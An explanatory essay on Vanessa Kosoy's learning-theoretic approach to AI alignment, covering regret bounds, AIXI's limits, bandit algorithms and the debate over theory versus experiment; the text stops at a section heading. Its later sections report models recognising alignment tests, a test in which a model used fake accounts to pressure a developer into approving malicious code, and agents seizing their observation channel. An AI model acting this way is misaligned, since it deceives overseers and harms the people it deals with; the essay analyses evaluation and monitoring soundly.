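# Deriving AI alignment designs from provable learning guarantees

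## Background: learning agents, values and theorems

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system act on the goals and values that its users or designers intend. Much of the work on it starts from existing systems. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. Other researchers first state mathematically what a safe learning agent would have to achieve, then look for algorithms that provably achieve it. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, begun in 2018, follows this second approach. It takes its name and many of its tools from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can learn, from how much data and with how much computation.

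Researchers define alignment in slightly different ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This definition is stricter, because a user may intend harm. Under either definition, much of the difficulty is that a powerful search finds solutions nobody had in mind. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting design used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

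That case was harmless, but Kosoy expects worse from more capable systems, as she explained to Will Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. She argued that human values are a narrow target, shaped by accidents of evolution on one planet. Enough blind trial and error will produce capable agents, as evolution did, but she sees nothing comparable that would give those agents human values.

### Agents and environments

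Kosoy informally uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. The word covers people as well as machines. The formal version comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn to act well from feedback. At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning whatever responds to the agent, returns an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1.

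A policy, written π, is a rule that determines what the agent does, given everything it has observed. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every possible future.

The exchange has no set end, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is

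U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps U between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63% of the total weight. With γ = 0.999, they carry less than 10%, so the distant future matters much more to the agent.

In general, the environment's response may depend on the whole history. A Markov decision process is a simpler environment with a set of states, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

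Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp that is either red or green. The lamp's colour is the state. One button, the switch, changes the colour with probability 0.9, and the other, the hold button, keeps it the same with probability 0.9. The agent sees the lamp and gets a reward of 1 if it is green after the press and 0 if it is red. If A is the switch, an agent that knows this will press A on red and B on green and see green after 90% of presses, while an agent that has the buttons the wrong way round will see green after only 10%.

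Now suppose the agent does not know the wiring. Its hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible, consists of "A is the switch" and "B is the switch". Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything, gives each hypothesis one half. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Say the lamp starts red, the agent presses A, and the lamp turns green. This had probability 0.9 if A is the switch and 0.1 if B is, so the agent's probability for "A is the switch" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent then presses B and the lamp stays green, which raises the probability to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. If the lamp had turned red at the second press, the two observations would have cancelled out and the probability would have returned to one half.

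A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected utility under the agent's prior. Every press of this machine is equally informative, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to press whichever button is more likely to give green. Its expected reward is 0.5 on the first press and 0.82 on the second, and approaches 0.9 over time. Regret is, informally, the utility an agent loses because it doesn't know its environment from the start. In most environments, learning is harder than it is here. Trying something unfamiliar usually means giving up a familiar reward, some actions do permanent damage, and the true environment may be one the agent never considered.

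The reward can be any function of the history that a designer can write down, not only a signal that somebody sends, and U then represents somebody's values. Whether values fit into such a function is open to dispute. Kosoy defends the assumption that they do in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), partly by appeal to coherence theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that anyone whose preferences meet a few plausible conditions acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. She treats these theorems as evidence but not as conclusive, and gives more weight to the record of theories that rest on expected utility, such as game theory and control theory. She finds the objection that people behave irrationally and so have no utility function deeply unconvincing. The record of those theories supports utility as a way to model choice, but it is weaker support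 for the idea that a machine could infer a particular person's utility function from their behaviour.

### What a theorem delivers

We can prove that the Bayes-optimal agent will, in the long run, see a green lamp nine times in ten. The proof assumes that the machine has one of the two wirings, that the buttons stay as reliable as they were at the start, and that the agent's computer carries out the policy correctly. If these assumptions hold, the conclusion is certain. But the proof gives no reason to believe the assumptions, and it covers only the lamp. If the owner wanted a green lamp only because green usually means that the heating is on, the theorem can be true even when the heating is off.

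Kosoy compares alignment proofs to proofs in computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. She says a proof reduces the problem to "becoming confident in the assumptions of the model". Some of those assumptions lie well outside computer science, and she expects that checking them may take physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

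### AIXI and its gaps

The agent with the lamp had only two hypotheses, whereas AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has infinitely many, one for each environment that a computer program could simulate. Its prior, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, formalises Occam's razor by favouring simpler hypotheses. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a hypothesis that is ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. Like the lamp agent, AIXI updates on each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

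Kosoy starts her agenda from AIXI because it combines learning, simplicity and planning in one definition. She also calls AIXI simplistic, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is organised around five problems with it.

AIXI is uncomputable because computing its prior exactly would require determining which programs ever produce an output, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Limiting the hypotheses to programs that run quickly typically gives an agent that is computable in principle but far too slow to use. Researchers know of priors for which an efficient algorithm is nearly Bayes-optimal, such as priors over Markov decision processes with few states. But these priors are too limited to describe the real world, and they usually don't assign higher probability to simpler hypotheses.

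AIXI is optimal on average over its prior, but this doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular environment. For example, an agent whose prior makes a harmless button look disastrous will never press it, so it will never learn that the button is harmless. Kosoy wants a frequentist guarantee, meaning that the learner approaches the best possible behaviour in whichever environment in the hypothesis class is the true one. The three obstacles are irreversible mistakes, environments where rewards are hidden behind something like a password, and the likelihood that the true world is not among the hypotheses.

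Another problem, which Kosoy calls value ontology, is that AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, while people also care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that an agent that scores very well on this type of measure is likely to seize control of its own observation channel. Kosoy objects to the obvious fix, which is to score each history by the average value of the unseen worlds consistent with it, because the average mixes many possible universes, whereas a guarantee should hold in the actual one. Agents with different sensors would also have no common scale for judging whether their preferences are aligned.

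AIXI also gives its own point of view a special status, a fault that Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. Its hypotheses are programs that predict the agent's own observations, and it treats shorter programs as simpler. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, and the same physics would be far more complicated if written as equations for the colours falling on one person's retina. Soares and Fallenstein raised a related objection, that Solomonoff's and Hutter's settings separate the agent from its environment, whereas a real agent is a physical part of the world it is learning about.

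The last gap is that AIXI specifies what an ideal agent would do with a given utility function, but not how to tell which physical systems are agents or what they want. A machine that is to learn human values needs a way to tell what humans want, even though they are far from ideal agents. A serious obstacle is that any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued on such grounds that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone values, while Kosoy argues that it can.

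She does not think each of these problems needs its own link to safety. Suppose nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency. She argues that an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI, and that an AI with it is probably unaligned, since alignment is a small target that an unexplained mechanism is likely to miss. The second half of this argument depends on the claim that the target is small, and someone who thought ordinary training usually produces values close to human ones would have little reason to accept that half.

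### Origins of the programme

The agenda developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on existential risk from AI. Soares and Fallenstein wrote MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, which set three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They wanted to know precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and why the practical system should be expected to solve it. They argued that theorists could already work on the first question, though the second had to wait for practical systems.

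Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and spent years in industry as an algorithm engineer, mostly in computer vision. She told Petillo that she began her research in her free time, that MIRI later funded some of it, and that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund let her work on it full time. She set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and revised it in 2023, partly because readers found it hard to connect the mathematics to its purpose. In the 2023 version she is fairly optimistic that the approach leads to a solution but much less sure that it will do so in time, with most of the work still to come. MIRI has turned to outreach and policy because it believes too little time remains for theory. Kosoy responds that policy can only provide more time, and that theoretical foundations are the most important thing to work on in that time.

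She now works with Alex Appel as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, put the past year's spending at about $400,000. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government funder), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. The appeal raised nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $140,000 for CORAL, about 0.4% of the $34.33 million recommended in that round.

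Kosoy names three current topics. The first, compositional learning theory, is about how a learner can exploit the fact that regularities in the world are built out of parts. This might exponentially reduce the data and computation the learner needs, and might also explain why deep learning works as well as it does. The second, metacognitive agents, extends reinforcement learning to agents that reason about their own reasoning, including their uncertainty about mathematical facts. The third is multiple agents, where learners form part of one another's environment. Several approaches to this topic use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may fix some features of the world and leave the rest open.

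Kosoy also publishes in mainstream learning theory. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists her, affiliated with the Technion in Israel, as presenting "Ambiguous Online Learning" on June 30, 2026. "Ambiguous Online Learning" studies learners that may offer several candidate answers at once.

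## Why prove requirements before building, and what experiments add

Kosoy wants the theorems first and the algorithms second, the reverse of the usual order in AI safety. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2021) calls Kosoy's order desiderata-first and the usual one algorithms-first. Algorithms-first researchers take an algorithm that might plausibly grow into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and look for ways to make it safe. Byrnes includes himself in this group because he starts from the learning algorithms of the human brain, and he also includes everyone who starts from today's deep neural networks. Desiderata-first researchers start with a desideratum, a precisely stated property that would make a system safe, and then look for an algorithm that provably has it.

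### Starting from the requirement

In the lamp machine example, the switch and hold button each work nine times in ten. A requirement might be that, whichever button is the switch, the lamp is green after at least 89% of presses in the long run, on average. A very crude algorithm meets this requirement. It presses A eleven times, decides that A is the switch if the colour changed at least six times, and acts on that decision forever. The decision is wrong about three times in ten thousand, so the long-run average is 89.98%. This agent isn't worth building, because it stops learning after eleven presses, but it proves that some agent can meet the requirement.

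Suppose that in one possible wiring the first press of A burns out the lamp for good, and in another the first press of B does. No algorithm can meet the requirement in both wirings. The designer learns this before building anything, and must then either weaken the requirement or assume more about the machine.

Kosoy treats algorithms the same way. In 2018 she described any particular algorithm as mostly a tool for proving that a guarantee is achievable. She thought some of these algorithms might evolve into something close to a practical design, but she was willing to discard them. One requirement can also cover algorithms that work differently. When Byrnes suggested that she had in mind algorithms that update the probabilities of a list of hypotheses, she replied that she was thinking about a class of requirements. Her example was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each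 action is in each state. It keeps no list of hypotheses, yet by her account it satisfies a Bayesian regret bound.

Kosoy starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them each time she finds a solution. One of her protocols for learning from a human assumed that the human's most likely action is always the best one. Another assumed only that the human sometimes takes the best action and never does anything irreversibly bad, and a later one assumes even less.

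Byrnes came to think that starting from an algorithm differs less from starting from desiderata than it first appears. Someone who proves that an algorithm has a good property can call that property a desideratum, and someone who starts from desiderata chooses them with particular algorithms and failures in mind. Kosoy does use failures this way, to check that she hasn't accidentally assumed a problem away. Byrnes still doubts that a proof of good performance can rule out dangerous behaviour not mentioned in the proof, and he considers this the important disagreement.

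### Kosoy's arguments for rigour

In 2018 Kosoy argued that a solution to alignment must rest on a rigorous mathematical theory. She wanted researchers to prove each mathematical assumption, or at least support it with considerable evidence, as complexity theorists do for their main conjectures. She gave three reasons. First, humanity might get only one attempt, and would then have little experience to check its assumptions against. Second, evidence from existing systems may not transfer, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether a result holds for a larger model or a different design. Third, the stakes are so high that a solution should be as reliable as possible, given the time pressure from competing, unaligned projects.

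High stakes make reliability important, but they don't establish that proof is the best way to achieve it. Engineers made aircraft very reliable by combining theory, testing and crash investigations. A single attempt would leave no earlier failures to learn from, so the argument from high stakes depends heavily on the claim that there may be only one attempt. The worry about transfer doesn't depend on that claim, and it already applies to ordinary models.

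In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy added two more modest benefits. One is that theory and experiment together can support extrapolation, even when the theory gives no numbers by itself. Suppose a theory implies that an agent's total mistakes grow with the square root of time, but doesn't specify the constant. If the agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps, the theory predicts 1,000 in the first million. Someone with only the measurement might extrapolate linearly and predict 10,000.

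The other benefit is vocabulary. Kosoy compares this to designing an engine, which is easier for someone who knows what heat, work, temperature and entropy are, even if that person calculates nothing. But the history of engines complicates the case for putting theory first, because James Watt's steam engines were at work for decades before Sadi Carnot published his analysis of their maximum efficiency in 1824. Engineers could build engines before they had the theory because a burst boiler killed only people nearby, and others could then build a better one.

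Kosoy expects any quantitative estimate of risk to depend on some parameters that nobody can derive from first principles, because they involve people and the physical world. Researchers might estimate these parameters from the evolution of intelligence, studies of the brain, experiments with weak AI, and physics. The design should be highly reliable even with cautious margins of error on these estimates. Kosoy also allows heuristics, methods that work in practice without a proof, provided they only add capability. If a heuristic fails, the system should turn out weak, but every assumption behind the safety analysis should still hold. She also wants as much testing as possible, in case the proofs contain an error.

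The condition on heuristics is hard to meet. Most of what makes current models capable is heuristic in this sense, and the training that makes them capable also shapes their goals.

### The comparison with cryptography

When Byrnes objected that Kosoy's kind of safety argument seemed too easy, Kosoy compared it to cryptography. Cryptographers prove that a protocol withstands every attack, given an assumption such as that a certain function is one-way, instead of listing all the ways an attacker might try to break it.

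A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplication of large primes is a familiar candidate. A computer multiplies two thousand-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product on a conventional computer. Suppose a website stores f(x) in place of each user's password x, where f is one-way. When somebody logs in, the site applies f to whatever they typed and compares the result with the stored value. If a thief steals the stored value and uses it to work out something that the site will accept, the thief has found an input that f turns into that value, and so has reversed f. Any successful attack of this kind, however it works, is therefore a method for reversing f, and we assume that no practical method exists.

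The same proof shows why a birthday is a bad password. Cryptographers define one-way functions for inputs picked at random from a huge set. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so a thief can run f on all of them.

An alignment theorem would similarly cover failures that nobody has thought of, which a list of known failures cannot do. But the comparison with cryptography works better for the proofs than for the assumptions. Cryptographers trust their one-way functions because many capable people have tried for decades to reverse them and failed, which is a kind of experimental evidence. The functions are public and exactly specified, and a researcher can break one without harming anyone. An alignment theorem might assume that a human supervisor never does anything irreversible, or that the real world resembles one of the agent's hypotheses. Such assumptions are harder to state exactly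 and vary from one deployment to the next. People may also discover that one is false only through the accident that the theorem was supposed to rule out.

### Does intelligence have a simple core?

A general theory of learning agents is worth seeking only if there is something general to describe. Kosoy conjectures that intelligence is a natural concept, the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in a world one doesn't fully know. If so, it could have a mathematical theory, which she grants nobody expects for Rococo architecture or the coastline of Africa. She is less confident that simple mathematical principles are enough to design strong AI. Her evidence for this stronger claim is that humans evolved to survive in one environment and then succeeded in very different ones.

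A reader objected in 2018 that the human brain looks like an enormous kludge made by trial and error, so human success should count against a simple design. Kosoy replied that if one simple algorithm solves a wide range of problems, evolution had a fair chance of finding it while selecting for only a few of them, because trial and error finds simple things more easily. If intelligence were instead a collection of unrelated tricks, each for its own problem, evolution should have produced almost only tricks for prehistoric life, and it would be very surprising that humans landed on the moon.

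Another comment proposed a view between these two, that intelligence is a large collection of innovations, each of which helps a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter argued that the human body is similar, with no simple core that lets it handle every physical task but many features that help with many tasks. On this view, the moon landing is not very surprising, even though there is no compact algorithm to find. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, roughly a spine, jointed limbs, and fingers, and that the remaining details only make it more efficient. She called the many-innovations view plausible but argued that only a few of the innovations matter if we measure performance coarsely, with running time "up to a polynomial" and regret up to logarithmic factors.

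This reply saves the theory, but a theory that measures running time only up to a polynomial doesn't distinguish an algorithm that needs n² steps from one that needs n¹⁰. For a problem of size 1,000, n² is a million steps, while n¹⁰ is 10³⁰, which would take a machine that does a billion billion steps a second more than 30,000 years. If the innovations that Kosoy sets aside make this kind of difference, they determine which systems anyone can build.

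Deep learning has since produced evidence for both sides. One broad recipe, pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning, now yields models that write code, solve science problems and hold conversations, which suggests that the learning procedure has a simple core. But the recipe works this well only because of a long series of engineering improvements, and nobody has a simple description of the networks it produces.

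### A trend that broke

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that bear on Kosoy's worry about extrapolation. They are the pretraining losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. OpenAI uses the term perplexity, which is the same measure on a different scale. It tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

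In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham at the evaluation group METR to fit a line with one bend to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the computation and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

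The cause is in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into units, which came with GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change can't have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast.

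In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation. OpenAI, on this account, failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the break also fits the many-innovations view, because much of the jump would have come from many modest improvements added together.

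Loss and capability have not moved together either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted held-out data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The loss of OpenAI's models showed little sign of this acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. In 2026 the reverse happened, and loss broke its trend while two broader capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. The article reports that METR researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because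 models differ in how well they use multiple units of output.

These gaps matter because OpenAI has proposed loss as a basis for shared safety limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) tried to measure the effect of everything apart from pretraining. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as capability at their frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially under a cap that pushed all their effort into other methods. This is the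 transfer problem that Kosoy described, in a setting where the measurements are fairly good.

The break shows that a forecast from an unexplained trend may be unreliable. It is weaker evidence for starting with theory, because the break was found by measurement and learning theory had not predicted it. A safety proof that held at every level of capability would not depend on the trend, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

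### What tests can rule out

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even capability is becoming harder to measure. Alignment is harder to measure than capability. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues through a chain of claims that its models' misalignment carries a low risk of catastrophe. It considers the models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also considers them very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause trouble, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also lists what could undermine the argument. For example, abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognise tests more often than the company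 believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but could not check that evidence. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers also lacked the level of access that Anthropic described in a later announcement about independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

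A particular difficulty is that models can notice when someone is testing them. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise the test. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model passes the test 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that doesn't recognise it passes 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 2%. But if a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.6%, and ten independent passes lower it only to about 7%.

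XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they were aware of the test. Existing theorems can't settle this because they don't apply to these models, but a theory of when a test can distinguish the two explanations would help in designing the next test.

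### What experiments give theory

Alignment theorems often contain numbers that we can learn only by observation, such as how often a human supervisor makes an irreversible mistake. Suppose someone proves that an AI assistant is at most five times as likely as its user to cause a disaster on a given day. This is fairly reassuring if the user's rate is one in a million, but alarming if it is one in a hundred.

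Experiments can also show that an assumption is false. A theorist might assume that a model under test affects nothing outside the test, but the developer in the Institute's evaluation is a counterexample. In her early work, Kosoy made a related assumption, that handing control to a human has no side effects of its own, and said it was unrealistic. Someone who knows how such an assumption fails can try to include that failure in the formal model.

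Some empirical researchers already organise their work in ways theorists could use. In *Implementing and Evaluating a Basic Per-Action Monitor for Safer Evals*, Haskins and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that blocks individual actions by an AI agent. They list the claims that must hold for the monitor to be effective, the evidence for each claim and the gaps that remain. These claims resemble the assumptions of a theorem, so a theorist could ask whether they imply that the monitor works.

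Experiments also reveal regularities for a theory to explain. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea and colleagues (2025) studied why loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training. They traced the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, where progress on some examples undoes progress on others. They began with trained networks and arrived at a mechanism precise enough to analyze mathematically.

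### The case for starting with experiments

Experiments can test the systems that companies already run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They judged the risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low, but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR each reviewed the assessment, which outsiders could criticise and Anthropic could improve on the following year. Learning theory offers no comparable assessment of any deployed language model. Experimenters also find failures that nobody thought to include in a formal definition, and they can start work before anyone agrees on a definition.

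Someone who puts experiments first can also question whether there will be only one attempt. Companies release models in steps, and each generation provides evidence about the next. Anthropic relies on this when it counts its experience with earlier models in favour of the current ones. The argument works if the properties that matter change gradually, and Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that they don't. The break in OpenAI's loss is weaker evidence of sudden change than it may seem, because researchers could still test each model in turn even though the pace of improvement rose sevenfold.

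Kosoy agrees that experiments are valuable, but objects that without a theory nobody can be confident how far their results extend. Anthropic's argument is open to this objection because it rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. That claim will be hardest to defend for more capable models, which people will most need to assess. But Kosoy's alternative is not ready, since by her own account in 2023 most of the work lay ahead. AI systems that write proofs may speed it up, but a company that has to decide next year whether to train a much more capable model is unlikely to have a theorem that covers that model.

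## What a regret bound says

The theorems Kosoy looks for are usually regret bounds, which prove that an agent's regret stays below a stated quantity under stated assumptions. To define regret precisely, let V(π, μ, T) be the expected total reward of policy π over the first T steps in environment μ. The regret of π is

Reg(π, μ, T) = max V(π′, μ, T) − V(π, μ, T),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The best policy may depend on μ, as if its designer had read a full description of the environment. But it can't foresee chance events. On the lamp machine even the best policy gets green on only 90% of presses, so the agent's regret doesn't include the one press in ten that fails at random.

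The Bayes-optimal agent for that machine has a regret of 0.4 on the first press, because its expected reward is 0.5 and an informed agent's is 0.9. It loses 0.08 on each of the next two presses and less and less after that, and its total regret never exceeds 0.625. The crude agent that settles on a wiring after eleven presses never corrects a wrong choice, so its regret keeps growing by an average of about 240 green lamps per million presses.

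The crude agent's regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. An agent that stayed ignorant of something that mattered to its reward would keep losing a fixed amount per step, so sublinear regret implies that the agent eventually learns everything it needs. It may never learn things that don't affect its best choice, such as exactly how bad a bad option is.

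With discounting, there is no fixed T, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the best policy's expected discounted utility minus the agent's. The utility includes a factor of 1 − γ that turns the total into an average, so the counterpart of sublinear regret is regret that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The paper's bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so the horizon must be 10,000 times as long to make the bound ten times smaller.

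### A row of slot machines

In the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in learning theory, a player faces K slot machines, called arms. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees its reward, between 0 and 1, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the known bounds. One algorithm it covers, Exp3, estimates each arm's total loss so far, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. Exp3 picks arms at random, and an arm's probability falls exponentially as its estimated loss grows. To estimate the losses, Exp3 divides each observed loss by the probability of the arm it pulled. If an arm had a 5% chance, Exp3 multiplies the loss by twenty, which makes up for the nineteen rounds in twenty, on average, when it pulls a different arm.

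With K arms and a number of rounds T known in advance, Exp3's regret is at most √(2TK ln K). For K = 10 and T = 1,000, this bound is about 215, or 0.215 per round. For T = 1,000,000, it is about 6,786, or 0.0068 per round. Multiplying T by 1,000 multiplies the bound on total regret by only about 32, so the bound on average regret falls by the same factor. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(TK), so, ignoring constant factors, Exp3's bound exceeds the best possible one by at most a factor of √(ln K), which is about 1.5 for ten arms.

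The bound holds even in a rigged casino where the owner sets the rewards. Regret here compares the player's total reward with the total from always pulling the single best arm, on the same sequence of rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that this comparison is hard to interpret if the owner reacts to the player's choices, because a player who always pulled one arm would have faced different rewards. In reinforcement learning the environment normally reacts, so the definition with V uses the rewards that the best policy's own actions would have produced. This makes regret harder to bound, because one early action can change every later reward.

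### Kinds of bound

Exp3's bound is a worst-case guarantee, since it holds for every sequence of rewards. A Bayesian guarantee limits Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. The best policy's score in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected utility, also minimises Bayesian regret. If any algorithm, however crude, has small Bayesian regret, the Bayes-optimal agent's is at least as small.

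A Bayesian bound also implies a weaker worst-case bound. Suppose N hypotheses are equally likely and their average regret is at most B. Their regrets sum to at most NB, and none is negative because no policy beats the best one, so each is at most NB. Kosoy uses this step in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. If the average regret is at most 0.01, the regret under each of ten hypotheses is at most 0.1. With a thousand hypotheses the bound rises to 10, which is useless when regret can't exceed 1. If the hypotheses aren't equally likely, we divide B by the prior probability of the true one. Under a simplicity prior like AIXI's, this multiplies B by 2^C for a hypothesis of C bits.

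Bounds also differ in when they apply. An asymptotic bound describes only the limit as T grows, while a finite-time bound holds at every T but may be uninformative until T is large. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms, for example, pull whichever arm could plausibly be the best given the data so far. For one version with ten arms, nine of which pay 0.1 less on average than the best, the formula in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey gives a bound of 540 ln T + 27. At a thousand rounds this is 3,757, although expected regret can't exceed 100 by then. At a million rounds it is 7,487, still slightly worse than Exp3's 6,786. At a billion it is about 11,200, against roughly 215,000 for Exp3. Knowing only that one bound grows logarithmically and the other as a square root is not enough to tell where they cross.

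Many regret bounds in reinforcement learning are episodic. They divide time into episodes, and either the environment resets after each one or the definition of regret ignores lasting damage from earlier episodes. In the second case, regret compares the agent with a policy that starts the current episode in the state the agent's past actions have produced. An agent that ruins its environment in the first episode can therefore still have low regret from then on. For this reason, Kosoy wants single-run bounds, which count all the consequences of every action.

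Some algorithms must also know the horizon in advance, and those that don't are called anytime. The anytime version of Exp3 has a bound of 2√(TK ln K), about 41% larger than the bound for a known T. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm is not anytime, because its parameters depend on γ. Its theorem is therefore about a family of agents, one for each γ. Before switching an agent on, a designer must choose γ, which sets how much the distant future matters to it.

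### Why an average is not enough

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives several reasons for wanting a guarantee in each environment. One is based on her proposal that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which hypothesis is true then means approaching optimal behaviour in the true environment, and a regret bound for that environment shows how much data this takes. Someone who wants an AI to learn human values needs such a bound to check that the AI will see enough evidence within a practical time.

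Kosoy also argues that because we observe only one universe, good average performance over many possible universes doesn't explain why an agent would do well in ours. She sees humans' success far outside the environment in which they evolved as a hint that a stronger guarantee is possible.

The argument from a single universe is weak if the prior gives the true environment a substantial probability, because dividing the Bayesian bound by that probability gives a useful bound for our universe. The argument is much stronger for a general agent, whose prior has to cover an enormous number of hypotheses. Some critics would rather choose a good prior and give up guarantees that hold in every environment.

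### The password game

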